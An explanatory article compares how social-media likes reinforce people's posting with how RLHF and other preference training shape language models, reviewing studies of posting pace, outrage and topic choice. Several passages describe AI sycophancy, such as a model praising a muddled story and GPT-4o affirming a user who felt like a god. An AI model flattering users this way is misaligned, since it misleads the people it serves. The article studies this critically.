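# Human approval as a reward: how likes shape people and how preference training shapes AI models

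## What does it mean to treat approval as a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries things and comes to do more of what brought rewards. Psychologists use the idea to explain the behaviour of animals and people, and engineers use it to train software. In both fields, a reward is the number that learning increases, and it often comes from other people's approval. Users of social media like and share each other's posts. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to give answers like the ones people chose. Likes, shares, thumbs-ups and choices between answers are all approval signals, meaning signs that someone liked an output.

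Suppose a woman posts pictures of her garden and her cooking, and usually gets about 20 likes. One garden picture gets 30, and in the following weeks more of her posts show the garden. Now suppose a language model is asked for its opinion of a short story with a muddled ending. It produces two answers, one praising the story as moving without mentioning the ending, and one explaining where the ending goes wrong. A rater reads both and picks the flattering one. After training on thousands of choices like that, the model praises stories more than it used to.

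When likes shape people and when preference training shapes AI models, someone approves of a behavior and more of it follows. The same few equations can describe both cases, but it is harder to tell whether the two are really alike or the comparison is only convenient.

### Rewards, policies and surprises

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to research on animals, citing Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that actions with good results become more likely, and B. F. Skinner's work on how consequences shape behaviour. Engineers borrowed the term "reinforcement" from psychology in the 1960s. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the general form, in which an agent chooses actions according to a policy and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A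 policy is the agent's probabilities of taking each possible action in a given situation. The woman with the garden might start with a policy of half garden, half cooking.

In many of these models, the reward prediction error drives learning. This error is the reward received minus the reward expected. She expected 20 likes and got 30, so the error is +10. A simple learning rule moves her expectation a tenth of the way towards what happened, from 20 to 21. It also changes her policy by adding 0.04 times the error to the log-odds of a garden picture (the logarithm of the probability of a garden picture divided by the probability of the alternative). The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.4, so the probability of a garden picture rises from 50% to about 60%, an increase called reinforcement. The step sizes, 0.1 and 0.04, are arbitrary, and a quicker learner would have larger ones.

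In this kind of model, learning happens only when the number of likes differs from the number expected. If the next garden picture gets 21 likes, the error is zero and nothing changes, although 21 likes would have been a small success a week earlier. If it gets 15, the error is −6 and the probability falls back to 54%.

The toy example leaves out a person's decision about when to post on social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) fits a learning model to more than a million posts and accounts for this decision by using a net error. The model subtracts the effort of making a post and the reward forgone by waiting from the likes received. The forgone reward depends on the average reward rate, which is the person's running estimate of how much net reward posting brings.

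The claim that likes are rewards for people is a hypothesis about what drives behaviour, and it could be false, or true of only some people. Lindström and colleagues describe it as an assumption and support it with brain-imaging studies, mostly done in laboratories, in which likes and other social rewards engage much the same brain systems as food or money. For a language model, the reward is by definition the number that engineers set the training to increase, but what that number measures is an open question.

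### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference-based fine-tuning means training a model on human judgements of which of its outputs is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a raw model that continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs on into governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Engineers first train such a model on example questions and answers until it reliably replies to what people ask. Its behaviour at that point, before any training on preferences, is the base policy.

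Raters then compare answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, these comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. The raters and their instructions vary a good deal between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three well-known collections. Anthropic's HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public website, gathers votes from real users. Community Alignment had annotators in five countries choose among four answers. Some interfaces record how strongly the rater prefers one answer, but Lambert notes that training reduced even Anthropic's early eight-point scale to a plain win or loss. Many chatbots also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. An answer can win a comparison without being correct,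 as long as it looks better to the rater than the alternative.

Nobody can rate every answer a model will ever give, so the engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters. It gives each answer a score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores, *a* and *b*, into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

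If the flattering reply to the short story scores 1.0 and the frank one 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the formula predicts that raters choose flattery 69% of the time. Fitting the reward model means correcting such predictions. When a rater chooses the flattering reply, the prediction was 31 percentage points too low, and the correction widens the gap a little. When a rater chooses the frank reply, the prediction was 69 points too high, and the correction narrows the gap by more than twice as much. If raters keep choosing flattery in 69 of every 100 such pairs, the corrections cancel and the gap stays the same. These corrections look much like reward prediction errors, but at this stage they change only the reward model, not the language model.

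The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every score leaves every prediction the same, so a single score means nothing by itself, unlike a count of likes.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, so maximising its score without limit can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. To prevent this, training usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it measures how much more likely the trained model's answers have become than they were under the base policy, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and large if the model now often gives answers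 that it once almost never gave.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who prove that such training can amplify agreement with users' mistakes, write the quantity to maximise as

mean reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

where β is the optimisation pressure, the strength with which training favours high-reward answers. (Lambert puts β in front of the penalty instead, so in the textbook a large β means more caution.) Suppose the base policy flatters the short-story writer 30% of the time and is frank the other 70%, with the scores as before. Flattering every time would raise the mean reward by 0.56. With β at 1 it would also cost 1.20 in penalty, so it is a bad bargain, and the best compromise is to flatter 49% of the time. With β at 3 the best compromise is 83%. The raters' preferences are identical in the two runs. The engineers' choice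 of β accounts for the whole difference, and nothing quite like it exists for the woman and her garden.

Selection can also apply pressure without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The pressure increases with N.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the base policy. The change in the model's probabilities serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the method has the same penalised goal but needs no separate reward model.

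RLHF is now only one part of a model's later training. Lambert describes it alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. AI models now supply some of the preference judgements, and the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest systems is not public. So a change in how a new chatbot talks is weak evidence about the effect of human approval, unless an experiment has isolated that effect.

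### When agreement becomes sycophancy

The short-story writer received what researchers call sycophancy, which is agreement or praise when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, it responded as if this were a powerful step forward.

The condition in the definition matters because a user who is right should be told so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, and grade each claim for validity before grading the answer to it. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower test, agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys, which suits a proof because it gives a clear yes or no. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers any case where affirming the user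 has displaced independent judgement, even without a factual error, and explicitly excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement.

Experts disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts in AI sycophancy and related fields, and 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems. Most counted open flattery as sycophancy, but not criticism softened to spare someone's feelings. The disagreement affects results. Ye and colleagues cite two benchmarks, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and the other as the least. The first measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the second measures validation in personal advice. A finding about sycophancy therefore needs to specify which behaviours were counted.

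### Who approves of whom

In the examples so far, people gave the approval, to other people for the garden pictures and to a model for the short story. Models can also give approval to people, as when a chatbot tells someone that their plan is sound or their anger justified. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studies this kind of approval by comparing a chatbot designed to agree with and support users' views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. It counts any active affirmation as sycophantic, whether or not it is deserved. This definition is broader than inappropriate agreement, but it is sensible for studying how being agreed with affects a person.

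People's approval acts as a reward for a model because engineers deliberately use it in training. Nobody builds a similar link between a chatbot's praise and a person's habits, so if the praise changes what the person does next, that is because people respond to praise. The two kinds of approval can also form a loop, since a person whom a chatbot has praised may then give it a thumbs-up.

Putting likes and preference training side by side amounts to making three claims, and they can fail separately:

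- Approval reinforces behaviour in each learner: people do more of what others like, and models do more of what raters choose.
- The learning process is the same in both. This asks for much more, since two quite different mechanisms can each make approved behaviour more common.
- The two processes strengthen each other, so that people and models who learn from one another's approval move further than either would alone. That needs evidence about the whole circle, and evidence about each half does not supply it.

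These claims can all be true even if nobody wants approval. The woman may post more garden pictures because she enjoys the likes and wants more of them. Or the likes may have persuaded her that the garden is worth photographing, and she would now carry on without them. Or she may have formed a habit that continues whatever response she gets. Her posting record could look the same in each case. Calling behaviour approval-seeking means that it is done in order to win approval, which is a stronger claim than that approved behaviour has become more common.

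Writing about AI has used "sycophant" to describe both a motive and a behavior. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do whatever it takes to make you happy in the short term, which describes a motive. It also gives the now popular definition by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, a tendency to give answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, which doesn't mention motive. Ye and colleagues say most recent research has dropped the motive, and they do the same because researchers can seldom observe intent. This is reasonable for measurement, but it leaves open what a model is aiming for. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models can have the same sycophancy score when one is seeking approval and the other is avoiding conflict, and the same remedy may not work on both.

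Researchers could test whether a model aims at approval, or has merely come to flatter often, by changing what earns approval. For example, they could tell the model that a particular writer is pleased only by blunt criticism. A model that aims at approval should then turn blunt, while one that has merely come to flatter often should keep flattering. Bluntness would at best suggest that the model aims at approval, because a model well trained to follow instructions would also turn blunt.

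## Do likes make people post more often?

Every post on social media has a timestamp and a like count, so researchers can check whether people who have recently received more likes post again sooner. The time between a person's consecutive posts is called the posting latency. Most research on it uses a theory about rats pressing levers for food.

### The cost of hurrying and the cost of waiting

A laboratory rat that can press a lever as often as it wants usually presses well below its top speed. Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, explains this pace as a trade-off. Pressing faster takes more effort (the effort cost), while pressing more slowly delays the next piece of food and every piece after it (the opportunity cost). Each second of delay loses the rat what it would on average have earned in a second, so it should press faster when food is plentiful. People doing laboratory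 tasks for money behave in much the same way. Griffiths and Beierholm (2017), in *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor*, report faster responses when the overall rate of reward is higher and slower responses when the overall rate of punishment is higher.

Lindström and colleagues carried the theory over to social media, with posts in place of lever presses and likes in place of food. In their model, each wait is a random draw from an exponential distribution, which gives many short waits and a few long ones. The average of that distribution is the person's expected latency:

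expected latency = exp(policy − α × R̄)

R̄ is the average reward rate and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The policy is a single number here, which is enough because it fixes the probability of every possible wait. After each post, the person compares the likes with the two costs:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

R is the number of likes and τ is the wait before the post. The effort cost is C/τ, where C is how burdensome the person finds posting, so halving the wait doubles the effort cost. The opportunity cost is R̄ × τ, the reward forgone during the wait. Subtracting both costs from R gives δ, the net reward prediction error.

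For a given number of likes, the best latency is the one at which the two costs add up to the least. Waiting slightly longer lowers the effort cost at a rate of C/τ² and raises the opportunity cost at a rate of R̄. The sum is smallest when these two rates are equal, and solving C/τ² = R̄ gives

τ* = √(C / R̄)

If C is 2 and the reward rate is 1 like a day, the best wait is 1.4 days. Quadrupling the rate to 4 likes a day halves the wait to 0.7 days.

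The formula treats the reward rate as fixed, but posting faster also changes it. Suppose every post earns R likes, however often the person posts. Posting every τ days then brings in (R − C/τ)/τ net likes a day, which is highest when τ = 2C/R. At that pace, the net reward rate is R²/(4C). Doubling the likes per post halves the best wait between posts and quadruples the net reward rate, which is consistent with the square-root formula.

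In *How fast to work*, Niv, Daw and Dayan derived the square-root formula for animals on a ratio schedule, where each press is equally likely to earn a reward however long ago the last one was. On an interval schedule, a new reward becomes available only after some time has passed. Waiting raises the chance that the next press will earn one, so the best wait is longer. Social media may partly resemble an interval schedule, since followers can tire of someone who posts five times a day.

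Nobody in the model solves an equation. People find a good pace by trial and error, through two updates after every post:

new policy = policy + α × (τ − previous τ) × δ

new R̄ = R̄ + α × δ

Suppose a member of a small gardening forum has a learning rate of 0.1, an effort cost C of 2 and an average reward rate of 1 like a day. She waited three days before her previous post and two days before her latest, which gets 5 likes. For the latest post, the effort cost is 2/2 = 1 like and the opportunity cost is 1 × 2 = 2 likes, so δ = 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. Because her latest wait was a day shorter, her policy changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. Her average reward rate rises from 1 to 1.2, which lowers the exponent by another 0.02. Since exp(−0.22) is about 0.80, her expected latency falls by about 20%, for instance from 2.5 days to 2.0. If the post had received only 1 like, δ would have been −2 and her expected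 latency would have risen by about 25%.

In this model, a well-liked post can either hasten or delay the next one. If she had waited only one day the time before, the same 5 likes would have followed a longer wait and raised her expected latency by about 20%. The policy update reinforces whatever change in pace came just before the good result. It is a policy gradient method, a family that engineers also use to train language models. Over many posts, though, a higher average reward rate shortens latencies, because each day of waiting means more lost reward.

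### A million posts and one experiment

Lindström and colleagues fitted this model to 4,168 people and just over a million posts, with a separate learning rate, starting policy and effort cost for each person. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014. The others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where money and fake likes were less likely to distort the results than on Instagram. The researchers compared the learning model with one in which each person has a fixed average time between posts and likes make no difference. Even after a penalty for its two extra parameters, the learning model was the better fit for about 70% of the Instagram users, and it also fit better on all three forums.

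Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or some eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high by their own standards than when it was low. On the forums, the differences were 8% for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening. For each 1% rise in the estimated reward rate, the wait was 0.34% shorter on Instagram and between 0.18% and 0.41% shorter on the forums. The square-root formula predicts about 0.5%. The relationship was therefore in the predicted direction but weaker than predicted, although error in the estimated reward rates would also make it look weaker than it is.

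A model with a fixed latency is easy to outperform. If someone posts daily on holiday and hardly at all during exams, a model that lets latency vary will tend to fit that person better, whatever caused the change. The estimated reward rate also depends partly on past latencies, because τ appears twice in the formula for δ. A spell of frequent posting with another cause could therefore raise the estimate and then seem to result from it.

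Lindström and colleagues ran a check that avoids this circularity. They predicted each latency between posts from earlier latencies, and adding past likes improved the prediction in all four datasets. But something outside the data could still affect both likes and posting. In May, for example, a gardener has more to photograph, and other gardeners are probably more likely to be looking at the forum.

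An experiment deals with that problem, because the experimenter decides who gets the likes. Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes on an imitation social media site. Each post received a random number of likes that seemed to come from other users, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varied between participants. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 20%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. This is the best evidence that likes cause faster posting, though the session was short and the participants were strangers.

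Likes affected some people more than others. The researchers found four groups of people based on their fitted parameters. People in one group had low learning rates, and a model with a fixed time between posts described them much better than the learning model did. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to get less out of each like, and each further like was worth less as likes accumulated. In the experiment, too, participants who reported more Instagram followers changed their posting pace less. Lindström and colleagues suggest that people with many followers get used to likes. Ten extra likes would probably matter less to someone who usually gets 2,000 than to someone who usually gets 20.

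### Reward learning mixed with habit

People might also keep posting at a certain pace out of habit. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (June 2026), Turner, Gunschera and colleagues tested this on 2,696 Twitter users who had filled in a happiness questionnaire on a university website. They developed their analysis on 1,138 users, registered the plan publicly, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558. Most of the users were not influencers, and half of the second sample averaged about one like per post or less.

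The researchers compared seven models, which differ in what sets a person's expected wait:

| Model | Expected wait before the next post |
|---|---|
| Fixed | A constant for each person |
| Changing | A smooth rise or fall over time, with no stated cause |
| Habit | A running average of the person's own past waits |
| Reward learning | A cost constant divided by the likes the person expects |
| Reward learning, two rates | The same, but good and bad surprises can count differently |
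| Mix of reward and habit | A weighted average of the habit wait and the reward wait |
| Mix, two rates | The same mix, but good and bad surprises can count differently |

The reward rule sets the wait to C divided by expected likes. This has the same form as the best wait in the earlier theory, 2C/R, with the 2 absorbed into the constant. Expected likes follow the simple learning rule from the garden example. The habit rule applies that same learning rule to waits and does not use likes.

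Suppose the woman with the garden pictures posts every two days and expects 20 likes per post, with a cost constant of 40. Her latest post gets 30 likes. If her learning rate is 0.5, she now expects 25, and the reward rule gives a wait of 40/25, or 1.6 days. Her habit wait is still 2 days. With a habit weight of 0.75, her expected wait is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.9 days. The extra likes bring her next post forward by about two and a half hours, compared with almost ten if she learned from reward alone.

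A model combining reward learning and habit fitted best in both samples, even when the researchers counted retweets instead of likes as the reward. They tested two versions of this model, and both fitted better than the 2021 model of Lindström and colleagues. The version with two learning rates fitted better in the first sample and the version with one fitted better in the second, so there is little evidence that people learn more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments. The results still support a role for likes, but habit may explain some of the changes in how often a person posts.

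The best-fitting model in such a comparison can still be wrong, because it only has to fit better than the others. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that should appear only if users learn from likes. When a post gets more likes than the average of the previous ten, the user's next wait before posting should tend to be shorter than the last one. They found this pattern in the Twitter data and in simulations of every reward-learning model, but not in simulations without reward learning. On this basis they reject the idea that likes play no part. They had not preregistered this analysis, and the effect is small. A surprise of one standard deviation in likes was associated with a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in waiting time. That is still nearly three times the effect in simulations of the winning single-rate mix, so the mix may understate the influence of likes.

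However, all seven models assume that the number of likes does not depend on how long a person waited before posting, which Turner and colleagues call unlikely. If followers give more likes after a long silence, a well-liked post will tend to come after an unusually long wait. The next wait will then tend to be shorter, because an unusually long wait is usually followed by a more typical one. This pattern would appear even in people who never look at their likes. Assigning likes at random, as in the meme experiment, would rule out this explanation, but the Twitter records cannot.

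People who posted more often had higher habit weights, and their expected pace drew on a longer stretch of their past. They were no slower than others to revise the number of likes they expected. Anderson (2024), in *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, tracked 400 Twitter users for two weeks and similarly found that the most frequent posters kept posting whether or not their last post had done better than usual. These results conflict with the popular view that heavy users are the most hooked on likes. An occasional poster's pace may therefore reflect recent likes more than the pace of someone who posts ten times a day does.

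The habit part of the model, though, picks up any steadiness in a person's posting pace that likes do not explain. A shop that tweets its specials each morning and a commuter who posts on the train would both get high habit weights, even if neither was posting automatically, as psychologists' usual sense of habit requires. Older people had slightly higher habit weights than younger people, and men had slightly higher ones than women, but the difference between men and women passed only the more lenient of the usual statistical tests.

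### Are teenagers more sensitive to likes?

Much public worry about likes concerns teenagers. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the 2021 model to data from 7,718 Instagram users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 with estimated ages of 30 to 39. The average learning rate was 44% higher among adolescents, while the effort cost was about the same in both groups. In this model, a higher learning rate means a stronger reaction to feedback, so adolescents should speed up their posting more when they get likes and slow it down more when they don't.

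The 44% difference in average learning rates is small compared with the variation within each age group, at only 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

Da Silva Pinho and colleagues also tested how well learning rates can be measured from posting times. They simulated users with known learning rates, then fitted the model to the simulated posts. The correlation between true and fitted values was only 0.18 for learning rates and 0.36 for effort costs. The fitting did recover the difference between two simulated age groups, so comparing group averages is defensible, but one person's fitted learning rate is a poor estimate of their true rate. This weakens the study's further finding that learning rates in 18- to 24-year-olds are related to the volume of certain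 brain regions, because that analysis needs individual rates.

The adolescents received about twice as many likes per post as the adults, 208 against 97, yet they posted less often, every 2.2 days on average against every 1.3. This difference is compatible with the learning model, which describes changes within one person. Two people who get the same likes can differ greatly in how burdensome they find posting and how often they posted to begin with. Comparing popular and unpopular users is therefore a poor test of whether likes speed up posting.

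da Silva Pinho and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own, with 92 adolescents and 102 adults. Participants browsed a feed of memes for 14 minutes and could post memes from a set that 40 people had rated earlier. In the first seven minutes their posts received 28 to 34 likes, and in the last seven, 6 to 18. Mood fell in both groups when the likes dried up, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale among adolescents and about 3 among adults. Posting latency did not change in the way the theory predicts. The paper reports no difference between the two reward conditions or in how the age groups responded to them.

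This null result counts somewhat less against the 10.9% effect in the earlier experiment than it first appears to. The reported statistic tests whether the drop in likes affected adolescents' latencies differently from adults', not whether it affected latencies at all. Its margin of error would also allow a difference between the age groups of well over 10%. And because the half with more likes always came first, practice or boredom could have hidden an effect of likes. For example, participants may have got quicker at choosing memes just as the drop in likes gave them less reason to hurry.

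The likes were also a weak form of approval. Participants knew that strangers had rated the memes before the experiment began, so a good score was praise for a picture somebody else had chosen to rate, not for anything they had done. The effect on mood shows that they still cared a little. Two experiments have now tested whether likes affect the timing of posts. The better-designed one found a modest effect, and the other found no clear effect.

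### When more likes come before fewer posts

Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, analyzed 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users with a simpler method that didn't involve fitting a learning model. They tested whether people post more the day after they get more likes per post than their usual, adjusting for how much they had posted the day before.

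The answer varied across the three datasets. Among about 6,000 users whose posts were collected from Twitter, more likes went with slightly more posts the next day. Among 601 people who had answered adverts on Twitter, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Among 1,089 people from an online recruitment site, days with more likes were followed by days with slightly fewer posts. Each dataset included some people who tended to post more after days with more likes and others who tended to post less.

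One possible reason, according to Mirea and colleagues, is that likes had less effect on people who received few of them, as many in the third dataset did. This can fit with the finding that likes are worth less to people with many followers, because they measured likes on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10 to 20 counts about the same as one from 1,000 to 2,000. A popular user may care less about each like but still respond more when their likes double.

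The definition of a reward also matters. Turner and colleagues note that researchers have variously used the likes on the last post, the average for the previous day, and the difference between that day and the week before. Researchers can simulate a learning model to see which posting patterns learning would produce, which gives them a reason to prefer one measure over another. A daily count can also miss reactions that take an hour or a week. Even so, a large, universal effect of likes on posting would be hard to miss in 17 million posts. The effect is more likely to be small on average and to vary considerably between people.

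In all three datasets, the link between likes and next-day posting was more positive in people with depression or more depressive symptoms, although depressed people usually respond less than others to rewards in laboratory tasks. Turner and colleagues found no relation between wellbeing and either habit weight or learning rate. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because Turner and colleagues' questionnaire measured happiness, which is only moderately related to the lack of depression, and Mirea and colleagues describe their effects as small. Neither study can establish what causes what. Huys and Orben (2026), in *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, observe that depression could make people more responsive to likes, responsiveness could deepen depression, or something else could produce both. They mention one study that followed people over time, in which greater sensitivity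 to likes came before a decline in mental health and not the reverse.

### From timing to motive

In these models, a "reward" is anything that shortens the wait between posts when there is more of it. The models are therefore useful for predicting posts, but they don't explain why people post. The woman with the garden pictures could post sooner after a week with many likes because she wants likes, because she takes them as a sign of interest, or because the notifications bring her back to the app. Her fitted learning rate would be the same in all three cases.

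Lindström and colleagues accept that people have other reasons to post, such as expressing themselves or keeping up friendships, but they infer from their model's good fit that reward learning is a major factor. The fit supports only the narrower claim that the time between posts varies with past likes roughly as it would for a learner maximising likes. It doesn't establish that people post because they want likes.

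Timing data are better for ruling out a motive than for confirming one. If someone posts at the same pace whether they get many likes or few, they are not adjusting that pace to win likes, whatever they say about themselves. The frequent posters in the Twitter studies come close to this pattern. They may still choose their words or pictures with likes in mind, but these models can't detect that because they use only the timing of posts. Studies of moral outrage on Twitter and of voting on Reddit examine what people say instead.

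To learn more about why people post, researchers would have to change how much a like matters to the person who gets it. Instagram has let users hide like counts since 2021. If a platform hid the counts from a random group of users, those who post out of habit should keep the same pace, while those who post for the number, or use it to judge whether anyone is interested, should slow down. Likes from accounts that the poster knows are automated could separate these last two groups, because those likes don't show that anyone is interested. Someone who still posts faster after receiving them probably wants likes for their own sake.

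## Do likes change what people say?

Someone can post more often without changing what they post. If likes do change what people post, this is called drift, a sustained change in how often a kind of behaviour occurs, caused by the rewards it receives. The woman with the garden pictures would drift if likes for them led her to post more of her garden and less of her cooking. To measure drift, researchers have to classify what people post, then separate the effect of likes from everything else that makes people think about a subject.

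### Outrage on Twitter

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of this kind. It defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. Brady and colleagues trained a classifier on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets about five public controversies, and it matched the human labels 75% of the time. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane in 2017.

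The researchers tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outraged tweets the next. Someone who is angry all week will write more outraged tweets and also collect more likes for them, so the researchers adjusted for the past week's outrage and the feedback it got. They also adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets. Doubled feedback for outrage predicted 2 to 3% more outraged tweets the next day. The result held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days. The link was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, as you would expect if they had already done most of their learning.

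Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can add up over time and across a whole network. One lasting doubling of feedback isn't enough for it to add up over time, though, because the estimate doesn't imply that outrage would rise another 2 to 3% every day. Five doublings, from 5 likes to 160, would predict about 10 to 16% more outrage, if the relationship holds that far. Outrage could grow more than that if the extra outrage attracts more likes, and outraged posts do tend to get more engagement.

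The researchers also tested whether outrage followed reward prediction errors, taking a user's average feedback for outrage over the previous seven days as the expected reward. Users in both groups expressed more outrage after larger positive errors. After negative errors, users in the Kavanaugh group expressed less outrage, but there was no reliable effect in the United group. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more easily than missing likes because platforms display likes prominently. If that is right, outrage could rise after days with more feedback than expected without falling back after days with less. But the estimate for negative errors in the United group was very imprecise, and Turner and colleagues found little evidence of a similar asymmetry in posting times.

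### Learning what is normal

People may also express outrage because those around them do. In norm learning, people work out what is usual in a group by watching its members and then adjust to it, even if they receive no likes themselves. On Twitter, users whose followers and followed accounts were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, even after Brady and colleagues adjusted for the users' own ideology. That fits norm learning, but angry people may also seek out extreme accounts. The networks contained more than 27 million accounts, so the researchers used the networks' ideology as a stand-in for how common outrage was.

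Users in the more extreme networks also responded less to feedback on their own outrage. The researchers suggest that these users could already see from their newsfeeds that outrage was acceptable, so they learned less from the likes they received.

A mathematical result supports this reasoning. De, Singla and colleagues (2019), in *Can A User Anticipate What Her Followers Want?*, model a user who wants approval but doesn't know what her followers prefer. Suppose the woman with the garden has one follower, who prefers gardens, and that she starts by giving both subjects a 50% chance of a like. She happens to post her cooking, gets a like and raises her estimate for cooking to 60%. If she always posts whatever looks best so far, she will post cooking again and may never find out that gardens get more likes. She must therefore sometimes try the subject that looks worse. De and colleagues prove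 that she doesn't need these experiments if she also sees which of other people's posts her follower likes. People in extreme networks may therefore care about approval as much as anyone, but already know what earns it.

Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets. For one group, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other, none did. In each of the next 30 rounds, participants chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet on the same political topic, posted their choice and saw how many likes it got.

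In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average in both groups. Before anyone had received a like, about 83% of the group that had seen outrage chose an outraged tweet, compared with about 37% of the group that had seen only neutral tweets. As the likes came in, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% a round in the neutral group and about 4% in the outrage group. In the second experiment, whichever kind of tweet a group had seen most earned more likes. The odds of choosing that kind rose by about 6% a round for neutral tweets and 3% for outrage.

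Participants in the outrage groups may have learned more slowly for a simpler reason than reliance on norms. Most of them chose outrage from the start, so they had less to learn and seldom saw how many likes a neutral tweet would get. The outraged tweets in the opening feed also displayed about ten times as many likes as the neutral ones, so participants could have been copying what was popular rather than what was common.

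The researchers told participants to learn what their new network preferred, and offered a possible bonus tied to the total number of likes they collected. The experiments show that people can learn from likes which posts an audience rewards, and that they will use this knowledge when money depends on it, but not whether they would do the same for the likes alone.

### Choosing what to post about

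Feedback might affect which subjects people choose, as well as how much outrage they express. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, studied this choice on Reddit, which is divided into thousands of communities called subreddits. In their model, each user has a number for each subreddit, called a propensity, and the probability of choosing a subreddit is proportional to its propensity. After each contribution, all the propensities shrink slightly, and the chosen subreddit's propensity grows by an amount that depends on votes and replies.

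Suppose the woman's propensities are 3 for a gardening subreddit and 1 for a cooking one, so she posts about gardening 75% of the time. She posts a recipe and it does well. If both propensities fade by a tenth and the recipe's reward adds 1 to cooking, they become 2.7 and 1.9, and gardening's share falls to 59%. Das and Lavoie fitted a fuller version of this model to 174,783 contributions by 1,696 users. It predicted where people would post next better than either their past choices alone or each subreddit's overall popularity did.

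De and colleagues estimated how many people use feedback in this way. For each user, they tested whether a model explains the choice of hashtag or subreddit better when it includes followers' reactions. By a strict statistical test, it did so for 53%, 64% and 82% of users in three Twitter datasets, and for 28%, 42% and 43% in three Reddit datasets. The Twitter figures come from small and unusual samples of 88, 45 and 45 people, who tweeted about politics in 2009 and whose followers often retweeted them. The feedback was retweets on Twitter and replies on Reddit, which can be hostile, rather than likes.

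News can create the same pattern without any learning. After the Iranian election of 2009, which supplied one of the Twitter datasets, people had good reason to keep tweeting about Iran, and their followers to retweet them. In *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media*, Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,145 users, half of whom responded to feedback, and let news events affect both what users posted and how much feedback they got. A model that ignored the events classed 99% of the users as responsive. When the researchers added a daily trend for each topic to the model, this fell to 52%, close to the true figure.

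They then applied the version with trends to about 7,000 real users on each platform. About 33% of the Reddit users and 14% of the Twitter users were more likely to stay on a topic when their last post had drawn more comments or retweets than usual. Even among these users, exceptional feedback on a post raised the chance of staying on its topic by a median of only 2 percentage points on Reddit and 6 on Twitter, compared with average feedback. Knowing the feedback improved the model's predictions by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about 15 points for knowing a person's usual topics.

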